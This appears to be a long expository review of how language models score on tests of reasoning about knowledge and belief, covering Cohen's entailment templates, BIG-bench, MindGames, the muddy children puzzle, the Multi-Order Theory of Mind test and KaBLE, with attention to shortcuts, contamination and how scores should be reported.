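A bare entailment item also removes most of what people do when they work out what somebody else knows, because it has no scene to reason from. The participants in the scavenger hunt used the setting. In the first experiment, they credited the character with the conclusion in 54 percent of problems when the character was in the same room as the object, compared with 33 percent when the character was elsewhere. Crediting a character in the same room is not clearly a mistake, since a person standing in the library can presumably see the globe. A bare item has no such clues, so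 it cannot test whether a model would use them. Some later tests restore them by asking what follows from a whole scene.

The remaining combinations are few enough that a programmer could list all the answers in a short table. For two people and two kinds of verb, the answer depends on which verb comes first, which comes second, and whose knowledge or belief the hypothesis is about.

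## How models have answered the entailment items

Cohen wrote the entailment items to test RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model much smaller than today's chat models. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it outputs a label rather than holding a conversation. The version Cohen used had already learned natural language inference from MNLI, a collection of 433,000 labelled sentence pairs, and got about 91 percent of MNLI's test pairs right.

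The verbs were common in MNLI, the model's training data. *Know* occurs about 50,000 times in the training pairs (sometimes only as the filler "you know"), *see* about 30,000 times and *think* about 25,000 times. About a third of the pairs were labeled "entailment" for both factive and non-factive verbs, so the model could not have learned from simple counts to associate either type of verb with a particular label.

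The model still failed the easiest control. Given "Michael thinks that X", it wrongly concluded that X was true in all but about two of 300 items, a score of 0.6 percent. It did very well on "Michael knows that X, therefore X", but apparently only because it treated every epistemic verb as factive.

### One model, three shortcuts

Cohen then ran two separate experiments, each time training the original model further on a few simple templates and testing it on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 14 templates. The last two rows are simple averages of the rows above them.

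| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? | Original model | First training | Second training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael thinks that X | X | No | 0.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Michael thinks he knows that X | Michael knows that X | No | 0 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Michael knows he thinks that X | Michael thinks that X | Yes | 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Michael thinks that Ann thinks that X | Michael thinks that X | No | 14.3 | 100 | 100 |
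| Michael thinks that Ann thinks that X | Ann thinks that X | No | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Michael thinks that Ann knows that X | Ann knows that X | No | 2.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Michael knows that Ann knows that X | Michael knows that X | Yes | 87.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Michael knows that Ann knows that X | Ann knows that X | Yes | 99.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Michael believes that X | Michael believes that Y | Yes | 93.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
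| Michael knows that X | Michael knows that Y | Yes | 92.6 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Michael believes that X | Ann believes that Y | No | 27.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Michael knows that X | Ann knows that Y | No | 28.3 | 1.3 | 100 |
| Michael forgets that X | Michael forgets that Y | No | 6.6 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Michael sees that X | Michael knows that Y | Yes | 94.3 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Average where the answer is yes | | | 95 | 82 | 0.1 |
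| Average where the answer is no | | | 10 | 56 | 100 |

Cohen suggests that the original model relied on word overlap, answering "entailment" when the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Other inference models were already known to use this shortcut. In the rows with two people, the verbs made little difference. When the hypothesis was the exact ending of the premise, the model answered "entailment" at least 97 percent of the time, whichever verbs the premise used. When the hypothesis skipped the words about Ann, it answered "entailment" 86 percent of the time for *thinks* and 87 percent for *knows*, although the correct answers are opposite.

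Word overlap cannot fully explain the results, though. Cohen also tried premises such as "Michael wrongly thinks that X". Adding "wrongly" hardly changes the overlap, but it raised the score from 0.6 to 46 percent, which is still worse than guessing. On shorter sentences, the score rose from about 25 to 88 percent.

Cohen used 3,000 examples for the first round of training. Half had the form "Michael thinks that X, therefore X" and were labelled "non-entailment". Just under a quarter had the same form with a factive verb and were labelled "entailment". The rest were ordinary SNLI pairs. The model learned this distinction perfectly, and Cohen had hoped it would do better on the harder templates. Instead, it seems to have learned to answer "non-entailment" when it found a non-factive verb and "entailment" when it found a factive one.

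The templates about drawing inferences revealed this rule. The model usually accepted that Michael knows Y if he knows X, but almost never that he believes Y if he believes X. It also concluded from Michael knowing X that Ann knows Y. In an additional test, it always inferred from a bare photo caption that Michael knew the caption's content.

This rule gives no clear answer when an item contains both sorts of verb. The scores suggest that the model usually followed the factive verb. After "Michael thinks he knows that X", it wrongly accepted that Michael knows X in 87 percent of items. It was right every time about "Michael knows he thinks that X, therefore Michael thinks that X", but the same preference for factive verbs would produce that score.

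The second round added examples such as "Michael knows that X, therefore Ann knows that X", labeled "non-entailment", to teach the model that different people can know different things. Cohen concludes that the model then followed another shortcut, answering "non-entailment" whenever an item mentioned two people.

That explains the rows about Michael and Ann, but not the ones about Michael alone. The same model answered "non-entailment" when the premise was that Michael *knows* he thinks X and the hypothesis was that he thinks X. A simpler rule, answering "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains an epistemic verb, fits every row. In the second training set, every example that Cohen built from a template with such a verb in the hypothesis had that label. A rule that looks for a name in the hypothesis would fit equally well. A researcher could distinguish the two rules with "Michael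 knows that Ann is asleep, therefore Ann is asleep", where the hypothesis has a name but no epistemic verb.

In both rounds, the model scored above 94 percent on the separate examples that Cohen used to monitor its training, but the shortcuts became visible only on templates left out of its training.

Cohen anticipates the objection that a model trained on so few kinds of example was bound to fail on others. Cohen replies that the rules can generate endless templates, so no training set can include them all. This is a good reason to test on new templates, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa-large couldn't have learned the rules from a broader set of examples.

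### Scores on the BIG-bench task

The first large models tested on the BIG-bench version did little better than RoBERTa-large. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 56.4 percent. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a quarter of the size but trained on more text, scored 60.6 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports both scores.

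In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, instead of asking the model to write an answer. This method always yields a usable answer, so badly formatted replies cannot explain the low scores.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues had most models answer "0" or "1". The prompt contained the premise and hypothesis, followed by "Is entailment?", with no definition of entailment. None of the 15 models beat the 63 percent baseline of always giving the most frequent answer.

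| Model or rule | Score on the entailment items |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 63% |
| Jurassic-2 large, grande and jumbo | 63% each |
| Flan-T5-xl | 61% |
| Flan-UL2 | 60% |
| GPT-3 (two versions) | 58% and 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Jurassic-2 grande-instruct | 37% |

AI21's three Jurassic-2 models each scored 63 percent, the best result in the table but exactly what a program would get by always giving the more common label. Three models of different sizes are unlikely to match that figure by chance, so they probably gave that label for every or nearly every item. Their score is therefore not evidence that they understood the verbs.

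Jurassic-2 grande-instruct scored 37 percent, which is what a model would score by always giving the less common label. But it scored only 6 percent on another test with two options per question, where random choices would score about 50 percent. It may have failed to answer in the required format on that test, and perhaps on this one too.

GPT-4's 43 percent is also too low for random guessing on 2,000 items. Either many of its answers were unusable or it consistently disagreed with the answer key. If it disagreed, it may still have understood the sentences but, like many of the people in Bio and Khemlani's experiment, accepted conclusions that were only probable.

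### What contamination can explain

GPT-4's low score is also surprising given its training data. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that the data accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, enough that OpenAI stopped evaluating the model on the benchmark.

Contamination normally raises scores, so it is a poor explanation for a score 20 points below the baseline. OpenAI's statement covered only parts of BIG-bench, and those parts may not have included the entailment items. The items may also have appeared too rarely in the training data for GPT-4 to memorize them, or GPT-4 may have been unable to use what it had memorized when the question came in a different form. The low score doesn't show that the items were absent from the training data, and it doesn't make a high score from a later model more trustworthy.

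Shapira, Levy and colleagues looked for contamination in SocialIQa, a different test whose creators keep a second set of questions secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on the public and secret questions. The researchers considered this inconclusive, partly because the models could have learned from similar questions elsewhere. The entailment task has no comparable secret set.

As a safeguard, BIG-bench includes a unique string of characters called a canary string. Developers are supposed to remove any document that contains it from their training data. The LessWrong forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string, as GPT-4 and two earlier Claude models could. The string must have been in these models' training data, but not necessarily alongside the test items, because it also appears in blog posts about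 evaluation and inside the canary strings of other tests.

A more ordinary mistake is to train on a test because of how its files are labelled. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports this mistake with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All of GPQA's questions are in a file labelled "train", although they are meant only for testing. Paraphrased versions entered the model's training data, and the model's GPQA score rose slowly, as it would have if the model had been improving. The developers did not notice the problem until outsiders inspected the data.

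The same mistake could happen with the entailment items, because TensorFlow's catalogue labels most of them as training data. The developers of the German and English model now check their training data for runs of words that also appear in the tests. This would catch copies of the items, but it could miss new items that use the same templates with different captions. A model trained on these new items could learn shortcuts like RoBERTa-large's without seeing a test item.

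### Scores since 2023

Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave the BIG-bench task to 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The models answered 82 percent of the items correctly on average. Some of the 12 had only three or four billion parameters, so the strongest models may well have scored higher.

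The study used 38 tasks to test whether models' ratings of their own effort, ability and confidence could predict their mistakes. Epistemic reasoning was not its main subject, so the entailment score is a single average, with no breakdown by template or label. The prompt also differed from the one used in 2023, which may explain part of the 39-point difference from GPT-4.

An average of 82 percent is well above 63, but a very simple shortcut could come close to it. Suppose a program looks only at the first verb in the premise. If that verb is one of the six on Cohen's factive list, the program answers "entailment", and otherwise it answers "non-entailment". It would be right on 13 of Cohen's 16 main templates, or 81 percent if each template had the same number of items. It would fail only on these three:

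- Michael knows he thinks that X, therefore X.
- Michael believes that X, therefore Michael believes that Y.
- Michael knows that X, therefore Ann knows that Y.

The BIG-bench task has a different mix of templates, so the program might score higher or lower there. There is no evidence that any of the 12 models used this rule, but a single average is not enough to exclude it. A model's answers to the four items about John, Ann and the milk could exclude it, because the program would give the same answer to both hypotheses after each premise and so get exactly two of the four right.

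### Models that prefer yes or no

In a related test, some recent models still favoured one answer almost regardless of the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on sentences containing words such as *probably*, *might* and *must*. For example, the correct answer is yes if a model is told that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether he might be there, but no if it is told only that he might be there and asked whether he probably will be.

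The researchers also asked whether each conclusion was *false*, which reverses the correct answer. They then calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and called the lower figure the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and random guessing gives about 50 percent. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50 percent.

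Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got 55 percent of all the questions right. When the question contained no negation, it answered "yes" nearly every time, so it was correct on 99.7 percent of the valid inferences but only 3 percent of the invalid ones.

The strongest models instead had trouble mainly with negated questions about invalid inferences, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 25 percent. Without negation, it scored 89 percent on valid inferences and 87 percent on invalid ones, and Gemma 4 31B answered about 98 percent of both correctly. The wording of some questions was part of the reason. "Does it not follow that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, and accuracy on questions in that form was 29 percent across all models.

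Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that allowed it and set it to the lowest level in two others. The same models might do better with more time to reason.

### Reporting scores by template and by label

Scores for each label would make the 2023 results much easier to interpret. If "non-entailment" is the more common label, as it is among Cohen's templates, GPT-4 could have scored 43 percent by answering 43 percent of the items correctly for each label. It could also have reached that score by recognising every entailment but only about 10 percent of the non-entailments, which would be close to what the original RoBERTa-large did.

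RoBERTa-large's overall scores are also misleading. The original model averaged 46 percent on the 14 templates in the table, and the version from the second training averaged 57 percent. But the second version answered "non-entailment" to nearly every item except those with a bare caption as the hypothesis, and its accuracy was 100 percent for one label and almost zero for the other.

Separate scores for the two labels can still fail to show that a model is answering according to the type of verb. After the first training, the model averaged 82 percent where the answer was yes and 56 percent where it was no, so it would have met the 50 percent minimum. The pattern was visible only in the scores for individual templates, some of which were near zero and others near 100.

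Researchers should report accuracy for each template and each label, along with the number of items in each group. They should count unusable answers separately, because a model that writes a paragraph instead of "0" may still have understood the verbs.

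## Testing what follows from a whole story about who knows what

The premise of an entailment item can be a whole scene, with a hypothesis that is still about what somebody knows or believes. A single-sentence template would state this in the premise, but here the respondent has to infer it from who could see what and who heard what. Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, generated and labelled logic puzzles of this kind by computer. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote short stories by hand about subjects such as infidelity, a death and competition at work, and called the collection the Multi-Order Theory of Mind test.

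### Knowledge as a list of open possibilities

MindGames uses public announcement logic, which describes how knowledge changes when everybody hears the same true statement. The logic starts with a list of every possible situation. A person knows something if it is true in every situation on the list that fits what that person has seen. An announcement removes the situations in which it would be false, so people may then know more.

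The standard example is the muddy children puzzle, a type of riddle that *Muddy Waters* (2025) dates to at least the 1930s. In the version in *Grounded Continuation* (2026), three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks them all whether they know if they are muddy. He repeats the question until they do. The children answer truthfully and at the same time, and they never miss an inference.

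In the table, M means muddy and C means clean, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol. The actual situation is MMC.

| Latest announcement | Situations still possible | Who can now work out their own state |
|---|---|---|
| None | MMM, MMC, MCM, MCC, CMM, CMC, CCM, CCC | Nobody |
| Father: at least one of you is muddy | MMM, MMC, MCM, MCC, CMM, CMC, CCM | Nobody |
| All three children: I don't know | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM | Alice and Bob |
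| Alice and Bob: I know. Carol: I don't know | MMC | All three |

The father's announcement rules out only CCC. The first round of answers then rules out the three situations with exactly one muddy child. In MCC, for instance, Alice would have seen two clean faces and known at once that she was muddy.

Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, which fits only MMC and CMC. CMC is already ruled out, so she must be muddy, and Bob can reason the same way. Carol sees two muddy faces, which fits both MMM and MMC, so she is still unsure. But if she were muddy too, Alice and Bob would also have seen two muddy faces and been unsure. Once they say they know, Carol can conclude that she is clean.

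The father's announcement helps even though every child can already see a muddy face, because Alice doesn't know that Bob can see one. For all she knows, she is clean, in which case Bob sees two clean faces and might think that nobody is muddy. Without the announcement, CCC would stay on the list, and "I don't know" would be true of every child in all eight situations, so the children couldn't cross any out by repeating it.

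In epistemic logic, K<sub>a</sub>(X) is true in a situation if X is true in every remaining situation that looks the same to person *a*. Two of Cohen's rules follow from this definition. The first is that whatever Alice knows is true, because the actual situation is always among those she cannot rule out. The second, closure, is that if X entails Y, anyone who knows X also knows Y, because Y is true wherever X is.

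The definition excludes false beliefs, though, because everyone in a MindGames puzzle hears every announcement and every announcement is true. Sileo and Lernould mention earlier work that modelled the Sally and Anne story in epistemic logic, but none of their own items involves a false belief like Sally's.

### How a program writes and labels the items

Sileo and Lernould used four setups, which differ in what people can observe at the start:

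| Setup | What each person can observe |
|---|---|
| Muddy foreheads | Every forehead except their own |
| Muddy foreheads with a mirror | Every forehead |
| Thirst | Only whether they themselves are thirsty |
| Red and black cards | A random selection of the cards |

The program first announces that somebody is muddy, is thirsty or has a red card. It then adds a random number of announcements, mostly about what somebody does *not* know. The hypothesis is about what one person can know, which sometimes includes what another person can know. Sileo and Lernould wrote "can know" because a real person might fail to draw the conclusion.

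In one item, Karl and Hyacinth can see each other's foreheads. The announcements are that somebody's forehead is muddy and that Karl does not know whether everyone's is. The hypothesis is that Karl can know that Hyacinth's forehead is muddy.

A program called a model checker determines the label by going through the possible situations. There are four, written with Karl first: MM, MC, CM and CC. The first announcement removes CC. If Hyacinth were clean, Karl would see this and know that not everyone was muddy, so the second announcement removes MC. In the two remaining situations, Hyacinth is muddy and Karl can see that she is. The hypothesis is true in both, so the label is "entailment", even though Karl still cannot tell whether he is muddy.

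This method avoids disputes about the answer key, and it can supply as many new items as a researcher wants. If models can solve puzzles with three people, the program can write puzzles with more. The test version has 400 items for each setup, split evenly between the two labels, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.

A dataset with balanced labels can still contain shortcuts. To look for them, Sileo and Lernould trained a small model, with about 44 million parameters, on 11,200 items. It answered 83 percent of a separate set correctly, and they assumed that the items it got right with high confidence contained clues to the answer.

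Some shortcuts are easy to find. After an announcement that somebody is thirsty, no one can know that nobody is thirsty, so any hypothesis that someone knows this is false, whatever is announced later. With a mirror in the room, everyone can always know whether a given forehead is muddy. A high score from a model trained on these items is therefore weak evidence that it tracks the possibilities.

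### Scores on MindGames

Models without such training did poorly in 2023. Sileo and Lernould tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and four versions of GPT-3, the largest with about 174 billion. Larger Pythia models did better when the prompt included five solved examples, but not when it had none. The GPT-3 models showed no clear improvement with size.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only 20 items each, and the models answered 12 and 14 correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's 70 percent runs from about 48 to 85 percent, so even the better result is compatible with guessing.

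One of GPT-4's mistakes is more informative than its score. Two people in a room with a mirror hear that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 was asked whether one of them, Robert, can know whether everyone's forehead is muddy. He can, because he has just heard that it isn't so. GPT-4 replied that he couldn't, because he had no way to be certain about his own forehead. It overlooked the mirror and answered a question about Robert's forehead instead of everyone's.

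Two language-technology researchers averaged 94 percent on 50 items from each setup. Most of their errors came from confusing "know that" with "know whether". Ann knows whether there is milk if she knows that there is some or knows that there isn't. The scores of two specialists show that people can solve the items, but not how well most adults would do.

### When the children cannot all see one another

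By 2026, the best models could solve the standard puzzle almost perfectly, even in an unfamiliar story. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave nine models puzzles with ten people. Some were well-known versions, such as muddy children or islanders with blue eyes. Others had the same logic in a new setting, such as gymnasts who each know which of the others have reached an Olympic final.

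However, the standard puzzle can be solved with a formula. If *k* people are muddy and the announcement says that at least *q* are, the muddy people first know whether they are muddy in round *k* − *q* + 1, and the clean people know one round later. In the example, Alice and Bob, who are muddy, know in round two, and Carol, who is clean, knows in round three. A model that has learned the formula can answer without working out what anybody sees or thinks.

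Gabay and colleagues therefore made a second version in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. No formula works here, so a solver has to rule out situations one round at a time. The table gives macro F1 scores for the four models that could solve the standard puzzle. This score combines how many of the "yes" and "no" cases a model finds with how often it is right when it gives each answer. A perfect score is 1.

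| Model | Standard view, classic story | Standard view, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

On the partial-view puzzles, guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 0.49, and always answering "yes" would score about 0.38. GPT-5-nano scored only 0.08, probably because it often chose the third option, "I don't know". That option was always wrong because the researchers asked only about the round in which the person could first work out the answer.

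Gemini's 0.50 is harder to interpret because it could come from guessing, or from solving a third of the puzzles and answering "I don't know" to the rest. As with GPT-4 and the curtains, the score alone doesn't show whether the model failed to reason or avoided committing to an answer.

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognise a familiar kind of problem and apply its known solution. The drop from standard to partial views is only moderate evidence for this, since partial views also require more work. The announcement that at least eight of the ten people are muddy leaves 56 situations to check, which is modest work for a computer but still a lot to get through without a mistake.

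GPT-5's results on the two kinds of story are better evidence, because the logic was identical and only the wording changed. It did much worse on the partial-view puzzles when they were about muddy children or another classic, which suggests that the familiar story led it towards that story's usual solution. GPT-5-nano did better on the classic versions, perhaps because it needed a familiar story to start solving the puzzle.

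The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 percent on the standard muddy children puzzle, which is about chance. The prompt required the answer on the first line, before any explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying couldn't work through the puzzle first. Their scores may reflect that format more than what they could do with time to think.

Other researchers have used the same family of logics to help models rather than test them. For example, *DEL-ToM* (2025) describes a way to supervise a model's reasoning about beliefs while it works on an answer, as an alternative to building a larger model.

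### Handwritten stories with true or false statements

The Multi-Order Theory of Mind test has seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. Street and colleagues wrote 20 statements for each story, 140 in total, and the respondent judges each one true or false. Half of the statements concern what characters think, want or feel. The rest are factual controls of similar length and complexity, which show whether the respondent has followed the story. Half of each kind are true.

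The mental-state statements differ in how many levels of nested mental states they contain. "Ann thinks there is milk" has one level, and "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk" has two. Street and colleagues also count the respondent's own judgement as a level, so they call these levels two and three. Their test covers levels two to six.

The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the United Kingdom whose first language was English. Each person read one story and judged one statement, and each statement received about 209 responses. For the models, they compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word and counted the more likely one as the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

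| Level | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 | 82 |
| All mental-state statements | 89 | 84 | 59 | 52 | 90 |
| Factual statements | 94 | 94 | 60 | 63 | 98 |

A fifth model, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement. It scored 50 percent because half the statements were true.

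PaLM and GPT-3.5 answered "true" more often when that option came first. PaLM did so 73 percent of the time when the question ended "true or false?" and 47 percent of the time when it ended "false or true?". GPT-3.5's rate fell from 44 to 23 percent. The order made almost no difference to GPT-4, Flan-PaLM or people.

The factual controls matter most for the weaker models. PaLM and GPT-3.5 got only 60 and 63 percent of the factual statements right, so their low scores on mental states are poor evidence of a specific problem with theory of mind. The models may have failed to follow the stories or to answer in this format.

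GPT-4's overall score is almost the same as the human score, but the human score is based on majority answers. For each statement, Street and colleagues graded only the answer that most people gave, so if 60 percent of people judged a statement correctly, the group got full credit for it. The average individual could have scored noticeably lower than 90 percent.

The researchers also tried out the statements on 1,440 people beforehand. According to the study's 2024 preprint, people did relatively poorly on 17 statements, and the team found 15 of these ambiguous and reworded them. This was sensible, but it makes people more likely to agree with the answer key.

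Street and colleagues describe GPT-4 as better than adults at level six, where it scored 93 percent and they scored 82, but their own statistical test found no significant difference. Each percentage rests on 14 statements asked in four slightly different ways, or 56 answers, so the gap is six answers. In the preprint, Street and colleagues took the results as evidence of abilities that go beyond superficial statistics. The published version adds a warning that success on the test may not carry over to dialogue or other natural settings.

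### Whether six levels are really six

People did better at level five than at level four, and GPT-4 did better at level six than at level four, whereas scores should fall steadily from level two to level six if nesting makes the statements harder. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process at level five, and that GPT-4 may have picked up this pattern from human writing.

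A simpler explanation is that the upper levels are not very different from one another. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how deeply the statements are nested. Street and colleagues had counted every mental-state verb, even when two verbs were side by side rather than one inside the other. If the respondent and these extra verbs are not counted, the statements at level four have three levels of nesting, and those at levels five and six have three or four.

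A deeply nested question may also be easier than it looks. If Sally had stayed in the room and watched Anne move the marble, with each aware of the other, a reader could answer the two-level question "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" just by remembering the move. In the usual story, the reader has to distinguish two events, because Anne's own belief depends on the move, while her belief about Sally's belief depends on Sally having put the marble in the basket earlier.

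You et al. call the number of separate events behind a question its *effective order*. It is one when Sally watches and two when she doesn't. In the Multi-Order test, the average effective order rises only from 1.0 at the lowest level to 2.0 at the highest, and no statement has an effective order above three. They used a language model to identify the events, so the exact figures are uncertain. But for 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three levels of nesting, the story states the nested state of mind, so the reader only has to find the sentence.

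*Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar problem in an older test for adults. One of the test's statements has nine levels and concerns what Frank realised Betty wanted Brian to think, and so on, about a shopping list. The statement is false, but so are 14 of the 16 shorter statements that a reader gets by starting at either end and stopping early, so somebody who gave up halfway would usually still answer correctly. The Multi-Order test uses the same format as this older family of tests.

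Wilson and colleagues then wrote new stories in which stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. People's scores on five-level questions fell from 80 percent with the old stories to 17 percent with the new ones, where guessing would score 14 percent. The story stayed on the screen throughout, so poor memory cannot explain the drop. In a second experiment, another group scored 45 percent with a large bonus, plenty of time and easier questions before the hard one.

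You et al. built a comparable test for current models. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol answered 92 percent of one-level questions correctly but only 32.5 percent of four-level questions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5 to 16 percent. With reasoning on, the four leading models in the study averaged about 60 percent on four-level questions.

People also struggled with these questions. In a small trial with three stories that they could not reread, participants answered about 9 percent of the four- and five-level questions correctly. At four levels, they got 7 percent right, compared with 42 percent of the control questions, which allowed an easier route to the answer.

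These results make it hard to treat GPT-4's score of 93 percent at level six as a sign of unusually deep reasoning about minds. They also lower the standard that "human level" implies, because most people seem to manage one or two levels comfortably and struggle beyond that.

### Minds or bookkeeping

A model checker solves every MindGames item, and Sileo and Lernould acknowledge that we might be uncomfortable crediting it with theory of mind. The muddy children puzzle can also be solved without anyone thinking or feeling anything. If each child were replaced by a device that could scan the other two for mud but not itself, and that lit a lamp when only one possibility was left, the lamps would come on in the same rounds in which the children would have answered, and for the same reasons.

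The item about Karl and Hyacinth supplies both the list of who can see what and the fact that Karl doesn't know, which leaves the respondent to work out the answer by elimination. The respondent does still have to understand that Karl knows what he sees, and that his not knowing something can be a clue. This gives some support to the view that reasoning about somebody's knowledge just means keeping track of what they can and cannot rule out.

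Real people also reason less reliably than the characters in the puzzle. If a real six-year-old says "I don't know" when asked about mud on her forehead, she most likely hasn't thought it through. Someone who understands children would conclude very little from her answer, and so would get the puzzle wrong unless told to assume perfect reasoning. For the same reason, a low score on MindGames is weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

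People also probably don't ordinarily reason by checking complete lists of situations, since each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) models theory of mind with this kind of logic and shows that the resulting problems are, in general, too hard for any known method to solve efficiently. People still manage to reason about one another all day, perhaps because everyday cases are simple or because they use rougher methods.

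With a story, a model must first work out from ordinary prose who noticed what. You and colleagues separated this step from the elimination. A model turned each story into a list of records showing who saw each event and who was aware that those people saw it, and a short program then answered the questions from the list. On a subset of 90 questions, the program got every answer right when the researchers supplied correct records, but only 73 percent when models wrote them. Most of the difficulty was in reading the story, a step that MindGames largely removes.

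The Multi-Order test keeps that difficulty, and its stories also include jealousy, hope and occasional facial expressions such as a raised eyebrow. However, researchers had to write every statement by hand and check it with hundreds of people, so the test has only 14 statements per level. The items are also public, so a later model may have seen them in training, whereas a MindGames user can generate new ones in seconds.

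You et al. combined some of the advantages of both by deciding who knows what before writing the story. This gave them labels that a program could check and text that reads like a story. Their method covers only definite beliefs about definite facts, such as where a cake is. It cannot yet handle a belief that a reader must infer from indirect clues, as when a guest says they like every cake except apple pie.

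## Testing whether a model keeps a stated belief apart from the facts

The scenes in MindGames and the Multi-Order test are invented, so a model has no prior knowledge of whether Karl's forehead is muddy. Real users, however, often say things that a model has good reason to think false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this situation, the Knowledge and Belief Evaluation (KaBLE). In one item, the user says they believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, which is a myth, and then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, but models sometimes fail to give it.

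### Thirteen questions about one statement

KaBLE has 1,000 statements from ten subject areas, half true and half false. Each statement goes into 13 templates, which makes 13,000 questions. The model answers "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". In the table, X is the statement. The table has 11 rows rather than 13 because two templates repeat others with James and Mary swapped.

| Question | Accepted if X is true | Accepted if X is false |
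|---|---|---|
| Is it true that X? | Yes | No, undeterminable |
| X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No set answer |
| I know that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No set answer |
| I believe that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No, undeterminable |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that X. Do I really believe that X? | Yes, undeterminable | Yes, undeterminable |
| James believes that X. Does James believe that X? (two versions) | Yes | Yes |
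| James believes that X. Mary does not believe that X. Does James believe that X? (two versions) | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No set answer |
| James knows that Mary knows that X. Does Mary know that X? | Yes | No set answer |
| James knows that Mary knows that X. Does James know that X? | Yes, undeterminable | No set answer |

A test can reasonably leave some questions without a set answer. For example, a user who claims to know that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis cannot be right, because it doesn't and nobody can know something false. If asked whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a model could answer "yes" because that follows from the user's words, or "no" because of what it has learned about joints.

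But this choice leaves the test badly unbalanced. A program that always answered "yes" would be right about every true statement and on 3,000 of the 4,000 false-statement questions that have a set answer, so it would score about 90 percent overall. A high score on most of these templates is therefore weak evidence of understanding, as it is for the faux pas stories in which the speaker never knew.

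Low scores are more interesting than high ones, because a model can't get them just by agreeing. The test also lacks an obvious control. After "James believes that X. Mary does not believe that X", no template asks whether Mary believes X, a question whose right answer would be "no".

### Users' beliefs and James's beliefs

Suzgun and colleagues published a larger version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covered 24 models, up from 15 in the preprint, including GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models are now old. The researchers compared models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, with GPT-4o and later models. The table uses averages from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press summary of the published paper.

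| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that X" when X is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in acknowledging "Mary believes that X" when X is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were 20 points better at recognising false statements, and they had almost stopped making mistakes about the false beliefs of a third person such as Mary. They had hardly improved at acknowledging a user's false beliefs. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models were 95 percent accurate on other people's false beliefs and 62.6 percent accurate on the user's own.

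If the drops are in percentage points, the newer models were right about 97 percent of the time when the belief was true, whether it belonged to the user or to somebody else. Their accuracy therefore falls when the user's belief is false, not whenever a belief is stated with "I."

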